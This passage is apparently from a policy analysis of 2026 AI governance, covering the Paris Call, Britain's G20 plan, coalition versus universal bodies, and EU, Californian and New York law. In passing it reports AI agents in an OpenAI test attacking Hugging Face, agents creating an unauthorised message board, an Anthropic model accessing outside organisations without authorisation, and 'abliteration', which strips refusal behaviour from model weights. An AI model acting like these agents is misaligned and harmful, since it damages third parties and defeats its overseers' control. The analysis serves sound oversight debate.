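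A hotline works only if someone answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. It also helps to agree in advance on what to report, and the nuclear precedent is encouraging. The Soviet Union was slow to tell its neighbours about the Chernobyl accident in April 1986. By that October, a treaty supported by states on both sides of the Cold War was in force, requiring states to notify others of accidents that could spread radiation across borders. A comparable treaty on AI incidents would be a much smaller task than building an inspectorate, and Amodei, Altman and Bengio have all asked for something like it.

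### Britain's G20 plan

Britain holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered the country as an "honest broker" for a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November, he told a parliamentary committee that nations must rally behind the principle that humans always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

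Burnham hopes that G20 leaders will adopt a Manchester Compact, named after the city that will host their summit. It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). These are close to the Call's demands, but Britain will present them to the G20, whose members include nearly every government with a leading AI developer.

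The G20 is a forum without a founding treaty or a permanent staff, and its leaders normally adopt declarations by consensus. Britain could obtain a political declaration there, but another body would have to run the institution. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the United States would press members, ahead of their December summit in Miami, not to establish new AI oversight bodies.

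Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can use its presidency to lead on guardrails but needs the support of both the United States and China. The Greek news site Enikos, citing Politico, reports in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026) that internal disagreements and a tight timetable are further obstacles. Its headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing", which suggests a fallback if the United States or China refuses.

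Britain will seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although members of parliament are pressing for stronger oversight. Waiting avoids rules that clash with those of other countries. But Britain would have more to offer in a negotiation if it had already shown that compulsory testing works, and if the talks fail, it will still have no dedicated AI law.

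### A coalition of democracies or a universal body

The argument for a coalition is that a few governments with similar legal systems can agree on tests sooner than 193 can, and are more willing to share secrets with each other. They also control important parts of the advanced chip supply, which gives them something to offer or withhold. Amodei's plan relies on this. G7 leaders were discussing a scheme for "trusted partners" in June, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

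The Toda Peace Institute's reply to Amodei makes the opposite case. It argues that verification requires access to the places where the risks arise, and a coalition has access only to friendly countries. Rules also work better when those who must obey them helped to write them. Many countries outside a coalition are among the most exposed, because their hospitals have little spare capacity and their infrastructure is poorly defended against cyberattacks. The effects of a biological weapon designed with the help of AI would also cross the democracies' borders.

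The same article raises the best objection to its own proposal. Almost every country belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention, but it has no inspectors. Negotiators spent years on a protocol to add them, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The article sensibly concludes that states should start designing verification for AI early. But the Soviet Union helped to found the convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, so a universal promise that nobody can check may restrain only the states that would have behaved well anyway.

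The choice between starting with a coalition and including every country seems to depend on the institution's function. A coalition can begin setting standards. ICAO worked for more than two decades before the Soviet Union joined in 1970, and its standards were still good enough for the Soviet Union to adopt. Incident warnings should go to every country, because any country's networks may be the next target and sharing warnings requires little trust.

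Verification depends more on including the United States and China than on including all democracies or all UN members, because American and Chinese companies train nearly all frontier models. A coalition of democracies would include at most one of the two countries, and the American government currently rejects international oversight. A universal body could in principle include both, but without them its inspectors would have very few frontier training runs to inspect.

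## The Paris Call for AI safety and security

President Emmanuel Macron tried another approach with the Paris Call for AI safety and security, a declaration that governments and AI companies would sign together. On 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, he brought together about 50 people in Paris and online to discuss it. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, took part. The Paris Call has about 900 words, more than three times as many as the September Call.

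The signatories say they want "to lay the necessary foundations for safe adoption". They describe AI as a driver of economic, scientific and social progress, and want to protect the public without discouraging research or wider use. The Paris Call does not include the September Call's central principle, that AI must remain under human control, but the signatories name the September Call among the efforts they are building on. They also cite the companies' Seoul commitments, the Security Council meeting of 23 September and the G7's Hiroshima process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023.

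### Who signed

The list of signatories changed overnight. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations. The next day, the Government of the Netherlands published a list with nine governments and nine companies.

| | On both lists | On one list only |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom (10 November) |
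| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia | Sakana AI (9 November) |
| Civil society | None | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French research institute Ifri (9 November) |

Those four organisations are probably missing from the Dutch list because it has no civil society section. Neither government explains why Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, is missing. It may have withdrawn, or an official may have left it out by mistake.

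Britain's late appearance is less puzzling. According to 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), Andy Burnham joined the meeting and thanked Macron for his work on international cooperation. Britain had declined to sign the declaration from Macron's earlier AI summit in February 2025.

Of the companies, OpenAI and Anthropic are the leading frontier developers. Microsoft trains its own models and supplies computing power to others. Mistral and Cohere build general-purpose models that are less capable than the leaders'. Black Forest Labs specialises in generating images and Synthesia in video, while Hugging Face mainly distributes other people's models. Several of the signatories therefore have to do very little to keep promises about frontier models.

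Google, Meta, xAI and all the Chinese developers did not sign. Of the six companies that signed the White House Accord, only OpenAI and Anthropic also signed in Paris. Google is willing to sign some voluntary texts. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Google joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia in signing the Dumfries House Principles in early December. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted these ten principles for "human-centred" AI after King Charles III invited developers and others to a meeting in Scotland.

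The United States and China did not sign either, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Other non-signatories include India, South Korea and the European Commission, despite its powers under the AI Act.

Five of the 20 countries that launched the September Call also signed the Paris Call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. The other 15, including Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, are on neither list. Macron may not have invited most of them, since there were only about 50 participants, including company executives and researchers.

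### What companies promised

The developers' clearest promise is to "implement fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". The promise covers training and internal use as well as public products, so it would have applied to the test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The text's examples include restrictions and pauses, so a company does not have to switch a model off completely.

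The developers did not say when they would use the mechanism, so a company could keep this promise and still let a dangerous model run. A better mechanism would not have changed OpenAI's decision in June to let its test continue. The developers also did not promise to let anyone else test the mechanism, which matters because a kill switch at OpenAI reportedly failed in September.

The words "within their control" also exclude copies of open-weight models, which run on other people's machines. A related danger is "abliteration", in which someone finds the internal pattern that makes a model refuse harmful requests and removes it from the weights. The developers agree that this risk needs attention, but they want to preserve the benefits of open-weight models. They do not commit to any particular safeguard, perhaps because Mistral and Hugging Face depend on open models.

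Developers also commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They commit less firmly to supporting evaluation by "qualified independent evaluators", which they will do only where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The last condition allows a company that already admits evaluators on its own terms to keep those terms.

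On internal governance, the developers recognise the importance of continuous risk management, real-time monitoring of new capabilities and reporting lines that protect their researchers. They say they are working towards a clear structure with adequate resources and independent oversight. The Accord is similar, but it specifies the layers of control, which the Paris Call leaves each company to design.

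### What governments promised

Governments made one firm promise of their own, to offer employees and other whistleblowers "secure and confidential channels" for reporting systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. These channels could be valuable because company staff usually learn of a problem before anyone else. However, most employees of OpenAI and Anthropic work in the United States, so a French or Norwegian official can hear their reports in confidence but can't protect their jobs.

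The governments also recognise a need for laws that clarify who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. Their stated aims are to protect the people affected and to give AI companies legal certainty. These aims can conflict. Legal certainty could come from a law that made developers pay for any damage their agents caused, or from one that capped their liability at a small sum. The signatories do not indicate which they would prefer.

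### What they promised together

In the Paris Call, governments, researchers and companies commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. They say the dangers that deserve most attention are misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and growing autonomy and misalignment, including loss of control. The September Call has no such list.

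The signatories also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include test methods, benchmarks, risk assessments and results. At present each company largely chooses its own tests, so outsiders struggle to compare models from different companies. A common format would help, but the signatories do not specify who decides which findings are sensitive. The same question had already come up when Anthropic redacted METR's evidence.

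The wording is strongest on standards. The signatories commit to "ensure strict compliance", throughout a model's life, with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. The authorities would supervise this with help from independent evaluators. The commitment would require nothing of companies in a country with no such standards. It has some substance in France, Finland and the Netherlands, because the EU's AI Act already requires developers to evaluate models that pose systemic risk.

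In the third joint commitment, the signatories call rapid alert systems "essential" and say that information should flow between companies and governments, between governments, and between AI companies. They want to share timely information about serious cyber and AI control incidents and about "precursor signals of serious harm". Including precursor signals is useful, because the unauthorised message board that OpenAI found in June was one.

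The signatories use weaker language for the details. They "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements, but set no deadline for a warning and do not define a serious incident. The listed channels would reach Hugging Face, an AI company, but a hospital or power company whose network an agent had entered would have to rely on its government to pass the warning on.

### Compared with the September Call

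| Subject | The Call, 21 September | The Paris Call, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Governments and the European Commission | Governments and companies, with civil society on the first list |
| Testing | "Mandatory pre-deployment testing" | A common evaluation framework, and compliance with national authorities' standards |
| Outside evaluators | "Sufficient access to assess risks" | Developers' support "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
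| Incidents | Shared reporting of serious safety incidents | Information on incidents and early signals, through rapid alerts |
| Shutdown | Not mentioned | Mechanisms covering training, internal use and deployment |
| Liability and whistleblowers | Not mentioned | Clearer laws on responsibility, and confidential reporting channels |
| Capability thresholds | Would trigger a meeting of states | Not mentioned |
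| International institution | UN members should "explore creating" one | Signatories see value in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
| Access for poorer countries | Governments should "ensure" it | Existing networks can make methods and results more accessible |
| International law | Applies to development and use | Not mentioned |
| Limit on pace | None | None |

The signatories in Paris agreed to develop ways of testing the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities, but they left any testing obligation to national standards. They did not promise to test every frontier model before release, though some press summaries suggested they had. Teige (2026), for example, wrote in *Finland's AI Safety Push* that Finland had joined others in pledging to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities.

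The Paris wording could be stricter than the September Call's ambiguous "mandatory" where a regulator sets a demanding standard, because it involves a public authority and covers the period before release. Where no regulator does so, it is weaker, because it contains no minimum that applies everywhere.

The Paris Call is a clear step back on evaluators' access. "Sufficient access" was vague, but an evaluator could at least argue that a company had provided too little. Under the Paris wording, a company can reply that more access would be inappropriate, disproportionate or inconsistent with its existing arrangements. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have now signed a weaker version of what 20 governments had asked of the whole industry.

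The Paris Call keeps little of the proposed international institution, raising only the possibility of a "cooperation mechanism" for sharing information about incidents. Five of the governments that launched the September Call signed the Paris text. They may still support an institution, since they cite the September Call with approval. But a company has little reason to sign a request for an institution that might inspect it, and most of the companies' home governments had not signed the September Call either.

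Like the September Call, the Paris Call does not limit the pace of frontier AI development. Its signatories want evaluation methods to "keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities", which is the reverse of Amodei's approach.

### Criticism and defence

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, thinks the Paris Call is too weak. She points to the lack of shared risk limits. Without them, two companies can evaluate equally dangerous models by the same method, publish the results in the same format and reach opposite decisions about release, and both will have kept their promises.

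CeSIA had earlier proposed a means of enforcement in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, whose title mocks the seven themes of the New Delhi Declaration. It called for an international agency, modelled on the IAEA, to set common red lines, which are limits that no developer may cross, and check that developers respect them. CeSIA expected voluntary principles to be abandoned, bypassed or ignored. The Paris Call includes neither the red lines nor the agency.

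On 24 September CeSIA had also made a more specific demand, to limit recursive self-improvement. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) contains the appeal, which the two organisations wrote with The Future Society. The Paris Call does not mention recursive self-improvement, yet AI Safety Connect was among its first signatories. CeSIA and AI Safety Connect had asked for the same limit seven weeks earlier, so they probably disagree less about what is needed than about whether to endorse a text that falls short of it. Yoshua Bengio's LawZero also signed, although Bengio had asked the Security Council for a licensing system.

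Macron defended the Paris Call as a joint effort. In Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, he lists his priorities as independent public assessments of risk, better sharing of alerts and accountability for developers, and concludes, "We must act together." He argued that safety depends on cooperation between those who build AI and those who govern it. The declaration also states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

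This approach makes practical sense because only a developer can install a shutdown mechanism or disclose what it knows about an unreleased model, and most of the governments in Paris have no power to order OpenAI or Anthropic to do so. A specific promise from Anthropic is therefore more useful to them than another appeal. Evaluators who already work inside Anthropic could check whether it has the mechanism, and employees or journalists could hold it to the promise.

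The drawback is that companies can refuse any wording they dislike, and the weakest passages are those that would have given outsiders the most power over the companies. Macron also overstated the result when he wrote, in a post that Stanciuc reproduces, that he had obtained commitments "de tous" (from everyone). Bessent attended the meeting, but the United States signed nothing.

### Follow-up

The signatories set no date for another meeting and no deadline for the common framework or the public repository. Nobody has to report on progress, and no secretariat or government is responsible for the work. The text includes no budget or penalties. According to the Prime Minister of Canada, the declaration remains open to new endorsements.

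The versions also differ on whether verification is a priority. On the Élysée's website and in the Dutch version, the signatories call for "tangible and immediate results" in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian version omits verification. The difference has little practical effect, because none of the versions specifies who would do the verifying.

The international network of AI safety institutes could do some of the technical work. The signatories recognise its role in making evaluations comparable but do not give it a task. Canada, France, Japan and Britain are among the network's founding members.

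Britain is the most likely country to take the matter further. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that after the meeting Britain still wanted to take AI standards to the G20 in 2027, but the G20 has no duty to take up the Paris commitments. The Paris signatories promised "immediate" results but set no deadline, whereas the companies' Seoul commitments had one.

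## Whether the declarations become binding rules

Neither the September Call nor the Paris Call has legal force of its own. To become binding, their demands would need action by a body such as a legislature, regulator, public buyer or court. Before either text existed, developers in the European Union and California had legal duties that overlap with the September Call's demands on companies, and some of those duties began as voluntary promises.

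### How a promise becomes a duty

California's SB 53 shows how a national or state legislature can turn voluntary commitments into binding rules. According to the law's opening findings, major developers had already begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported enough to protect the public. These are the frameworks that companies promised in Seoul. Lawmakers also drew on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025), an expert report published three months before the governor signed the bill. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their frameworks and follow them. A company that promises in its framework to use outside testers, and then doesn't, can now face a civil penalty.

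Britain planned something similar. Its technology ministry, DSIT, wrote in *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* that legislation would place "binding requirements" on the handful of companies developing the most powerful systems and build on the Bletchley and Seoul commitments. The government had announced this in the 2024 King's Speech, but it now wants an international agreement first. Declarations can therefore delay a law as well as prepare for one, since a government that is still negotiating can argue that national rules would be premature.

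The EU has given a voluntary code of practice some legal weight. Its AI Act sets broad duties for developers of the most capable models, and the code explains how to meet them. Developers don't have to sign it, but those that don't must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

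The Act also gives the European Commission a more direct way to make a developer's commitments binding. Under Article 93, in the Commission's consolidated text, a developer in talks with the Commission can offer measures to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make that offer binding by decision. If OpenAI offered the shutdown mechanism it promised in Paris, the Commission could make the promise a legal duty without a new law.

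Public buyers can usually impose requirements on companies sooner than a treaty can, because states have to negotiate and ratify a treaty, and often pass national legislation, before it binds companies. If a Norwegian hospital trust buys access to a model only on condition that an independent evaluator has tested it, the trust can enforce that condition through the contract, even though the testing standard is not law. Such conditions affect only companies that want the contract, and European procurement rules require the conditions to relate to the purchase.

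Courts can also give soft law some force when they decide what counts as reasonable care. In 1932 an American appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. No statute required radios and few tug owners supplied them, but the judges thought a careful owner would have. A person harmed by an AI agent could make a similar argument, citing the Seoul commitments or the Paris Call as evidence that developers themselves considered independent testing and shutdown mechanisms feasible. A judge could disagree, and the argument is available only after someone has been harmed. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) mentions a lawsuit connected to the Hugging Face attack, which may give a court an early chance to consider the question.

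### Acid rain and cybersecurity

In the 1980s, a non-binding declaration on sulphur emissions was followed by a binding treaty. Sulphur from British and continental power stations was acidifying lakes in Scandinavia and killing the fish. In March 1984, ministers from ten countries met in Ottawa and declared that they would cut their sulphur emissions by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. Sixteen months later, in Helsinki, 21 states signed a protocol that made the same cut a legal duty, and it came into force in 1987. Canada, Denmark, Finland, Germany (then West Germany), the Netherlands and Norway were among the ten countries in Ottawa and among the first to sign the Call.

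The United States and Britain stayed out of the small coalition that started the process. Britain, the largest emitter in western Europe, nevertheless accepted cuts at its power stations in 1988 under a European Community directive.

The parties to the protocol cut their emissions by more than half by 1993, well beyond the target, but it is doubtful how much the protocol contributed. In 2005, the political scientists Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova compared countries that ratified it with countries that did not. They reported no discernible effect after accounting for the greater likelihood that countries already inclined to cut emissions would ratify. So even a declaration that becomes law may mainly record what its signatories were going to do anyway.

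By contrast, President Macron's earlier Paris Call, for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, has not led to a treaty. He launched it in November 2018 with the support of more than 50 governments and many companies, including Microsoft and Google. Its nine principles included protecting critical infrastructure from attack and making digital products secure throughout their life cycle. The United States joined three years later. The United Nations adopted a cybercrime convention in 2024, but it grew out of a proposal by Russia, which had not signed the Paris Call. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 resembles the principle on secure products, though the EU had its own reasons for passing it.

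The acid rain declaration had far fewer signatories, so breadth of support does not explain the difference. Several other conditions do:

- **A measurable promise.** The ministers in Ottawa chose a percentage, a starting year and a deadline. The cybersecurity principles had none of these.
- **An existing treaty.** European and North American states had agreed a convention on air pollution in 1979, with a shared monitoring network. Negotiators only had to add a protocol.
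- **Control over the conduct.** Governments could regulate the power stations on their own territory. Many of the worst cyberattacks come from countries that had not signed, often from people whom their governments protect.
- **A known remedy.** Engineers already knew how to remove sulphur from fuel and smoke, and roughly what it would cost.

The September Call is closer to the cybersecurity text on nearly all of these conditions. It contains no number or deadline, and the signatories do not control the laboratories that train frontier models. Evaluators still disagree about how to measure dangerous capabilities. One important condition is more favourable than in 2018, because the EU already had a binding law when the signatories wrote the Call.

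### What the law already requires

The EU AI Act's rules for models with systemic risk normally apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Article 51 also allows the Commission to designate a model trained with fewer operations, and to change the threshold as technology develops. Developers must test these models with current methods, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and reduce any systemic risks they find. Article 55, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires them to protect the model from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

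The code of practice gives developers between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack one day after finding the evidence, so even the two-day deadline would not have made it act faster. The earlier warning, when staff found the agents' message board in June, would probably not have counted as an incident.

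The code also asks developers to send a safety report before release to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. It asks them to use independent outside evaluators as well, unless the model closely resembles an existing safe one or no qualified evaluator is available. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the code's safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

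Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce all this. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the AI Office can first request documents, then evaluate the model itself, with access to source code if necessary, and finally demand that the developer reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. Under Article 101, a developer that fails to comply at any step risks the Act's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover, or 15 million euros if its turnover is below 500 million.

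American state law is mainly about disclosure. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European figure, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most of the definition of such an incident depends on death, injury or a catastrophe, none of which the July attack involved. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so OpenAI's lawyers could have argued either that the attack qualified or that it did not.

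New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. New York kept a 72-hour reporting deadline, which is shorter than California's, and created an office in its financial regulator to receive the reports.

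The Trump administration has tried to weaken both laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress has not passed any of the proposals that would override state AI laws.

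The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has the only international treaty devoted to AI. Its framework convention opened for signature in September 2024. Canada, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, the EU and, under President Biden, the United States have signed it. Signing creates no duty to comply, and the convention needs five ratifications to take effect. It had fewer than five at the start of 2026. States that ratify must require testing of AI systems before first use "where appropriate". They can choose how far to apply the duties to private companies, and the convention largely exempts research and national defence.

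| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Binds only states that ratify it |
| Models covered | Above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or designated by the Commission | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | No threshold |
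| Testing before release | Compulsory | As the developer's own framework provides | As the developer's own framework provides | "Where appropriate" |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours | None |
| Highest penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations | None |
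| Power to withdraw a model | Yes | No | No | Left to each state |

The Call's demand for company testing would add to existing legal requirements in California but not in the EU. Its more original demands concern relations between countries. No law in the table obliges the EU to share an incident report with Kenya or gives poorer countries access to trusted evaluation. European confidentiality rules may make sharing harder, since they protect the information developers hand over, including trade secrets.

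### One model in Spain, Norway and Kenya

Suppose a Californian developer with annual revenue of $40 billion has trained a model using 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and plans to release it as an online service in Spain, Norway and Kenya on the same day.

| | Who can require tests before release | Who sees the results | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Nobody directly, but the developer must follow its own framework | The public sees a summary, and the state receives confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Nobody under SB 53 |
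| Spain | The European Commission | The AI Office | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Norway | The same EU rules, once Norway has adopted them | Norwegian authorities have no automatic right to the AI Office's file | Depends on how Norway adopts the EU rules |
| Kenya | No authority specifically responsible for frontier models | Whatever the developer publishes | Authorities can act under data protection or other general laws |

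Spain's prime minister signed the Call, but his government would have little say over the model. Spain's AI supervisory agency, in A Coruña, deals mainly with uses such as recruitment software, while the Commission has the powers over general-purpose models. The developer has to notify the Commission that its model exceeds the threshold and, if it has signed the code, send its safety report, but it does not have to wait for permission. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the Commission can evaluate a model before release, but the launch goes ahead if the Commission does nothing.

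If the Commission demanded a restriction and the developer refused, the fine could reach $1.2 billion. A violation of SB 53 would cost the same developer at most $1 million, which it earns in about 13 minutes. California therefore relies much more on publicity and the developer's reputation than on the penalty.

Norway belongs to the European Economic Area, which extends most EU market rules to three countries outside the Union. EU rules apply in those countries only after being added to the EEA agreement and to national law. The Norwegian government sent out a draft AI law for consultation in 2025 for this purpose. Norway, which started the Call, depends on the decisions of the EU institutions that write the rules but has no vote in them.

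Kenya has shown that it can stop a foreign technology product. In August 2023 its interior ministry suspended Worldcoin, a project co-founded by Sam Altman that scanned people's eyes in return for cryptocurrency, and in 2025 the High Court ordered the data deleted. But Worldcoin had scanned hundreds of thousands of Kenyans before the suspension, and the court case was about personal data. A Kenyan official worried about cyberattacks would first need to know what the model can do, but the AI Office's file is confidential.

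Testing and restriction also differ in how far their benefits reach. Once the developer has tested the model for Spain and fixed the problems it found, Kenyans use the safer version too. Withdrawing the model in the EU doesn't protect Kenyans, and the developer could respond by selling it everywhere else. An agent that escaped from a server in a country where the model was still sold could then attack networks in Spain.

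### What signatories have done since September

Norway has followed up most visibly. On 6 November, Micaelsen announced that the safety of the most advanced models would be Norway's main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that the ministry presented this as a follow-up to the Call. The cooperation covers eight countries, including Sweden and Lithuania, which were not among the Call's first signatories. It could produce common purchasing conditions or a shared team of evaluators, but the announcement included neither a bill nor a budget. At the same meeting, ministers adopted a joint statement that addresses their dependence on a few digital suppliers and proposes closer cooperation on buying cloud services.

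The European Commission has done more, though under powers it had before the Call. The AI Office made its first formal requests on 24 August, four weeks before the launch, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of the riskiest models received extra questions about testing and incident reporting. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which the Paris signatories promised to provide in November.

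In mid-October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first enforcement test of the EU's rules. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the report, the requests concern the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

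Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and one of the models in OpenAI's test was an internal research prototype. But developers also have to assess risks that stem from a model's development, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* extends the rules to some models used only internally, if the work is essential to a product or affects the rights of people in the EU. If the Act does not cover these incidents, the most powerful regulator among the Call's signatories will have no authority over the kind of test that prompted the Call.

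The Commission has asked for 38 more posts at the AI Office to handle enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget, a request that also predates the Call. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in November to back full enforcement, and that Brussels was considering a global AI deal now that the American elections were over.

### The argument over effectiveness

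On the day of the launch, a radio presenter asked Micaelsen what an appeal changes. He conceded, "Nei, det kan du si" (roughly, "Well, you could say that"), Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen report.

Sceptics can point out that even governments with legal powers have struggled to use them. Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July attack from a company's blog post. The AI Office is also small for its task. A Commission official told Soares that 34 people worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Anthropic is moving more people than that into its own safety and security work. Until governments can hire enough specialists, they will depend on the companies they supervise for information and expertise.

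Vague duties are a problem in binding law too. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the European code leaves open the criteria for reporting a serious incident, which gives developers some leeway. A declaration with no definitions gives them much more. Stanciuc reported CeSIA's complaint that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, and it applies equally to the September Call. Regulators can clarify a vague law through guidance and court cases, but nobody is responsible for clarifying the September Call.

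Competition between states may be harder to overcome. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering" and said China had no plans to slow down. A government that delays a powerful model may also deny it to its own companies while their competitors abroad use it. And the United States can punish regulators who act against American firms. When the EU announced an 890 million euro fine against Google under its digital competition rules, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". A commissioner deciding whether to withdraw an American AI model would have to expect similar threats.

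Developers can avoid scrutiny when it is voluntary. White reports that Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the most capable public testing teams in the world. No law required the company to do so, though its chief executive was calling for compulsory outside evaluation that same week.

Defenders of declarations usually expect them to influence law indirectly, and there is some evidence that the Call has done so. When Virkkunen announced the inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, she repeated the Call's central principle word for word, saying that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Her authority came from the AI Act, and the inquiries would probably have happened anyway. But she could appeal to a standard that 20 governments had publicly accepted, which was useful because officials often need political support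 more than new powers.

Leaders of eight EU countries signed the Call at its launch. If the Commission restricts a model and the US threatens tariffs in response, those leaders may find it harder to ask the Commission to back down because they have publicly demanded control of frontier AI. This effect is plausible but untested, and governments have abandoned firmer commitments when jobs or exports were at risk.

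The signatories' market power is their best practical argument. The EU alone has about 450 million people, and few developers would give up that market to avoid a test. But the threat of exclusion becomes less believable as hospitals, banks and ministries come to depend on the models. Signatories outside the EU, such as Australia and Singapore, would have to create powers comparable to the EU's before they could add much to the threat.

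The Future of Life Institute wants governments to use this power at once. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), the institute's president asked every country to require licences before a model's development and before its release, and to shut out companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. He also wanted criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement. Four days later the institute's policy director, Mark Brakel, responded to the Call. In the title of his statement, he demanded pressure on AI companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, which the signatories had not mentioned.

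Aguirre's demands are much clearer than the Call's, but the signatories could carry out only some of them on their own. Each signatory can keep unlicensed models out of its own market, and most could make companies liable for harm done there. A licence for development would have to come from the country where the training takes place, which is nearly always the United States or China. Norway, for example, has no jurisdiction over a Californian laboratory. Signatories could prosecute an executive in California only if he travelled abroad or the American government extradited him.

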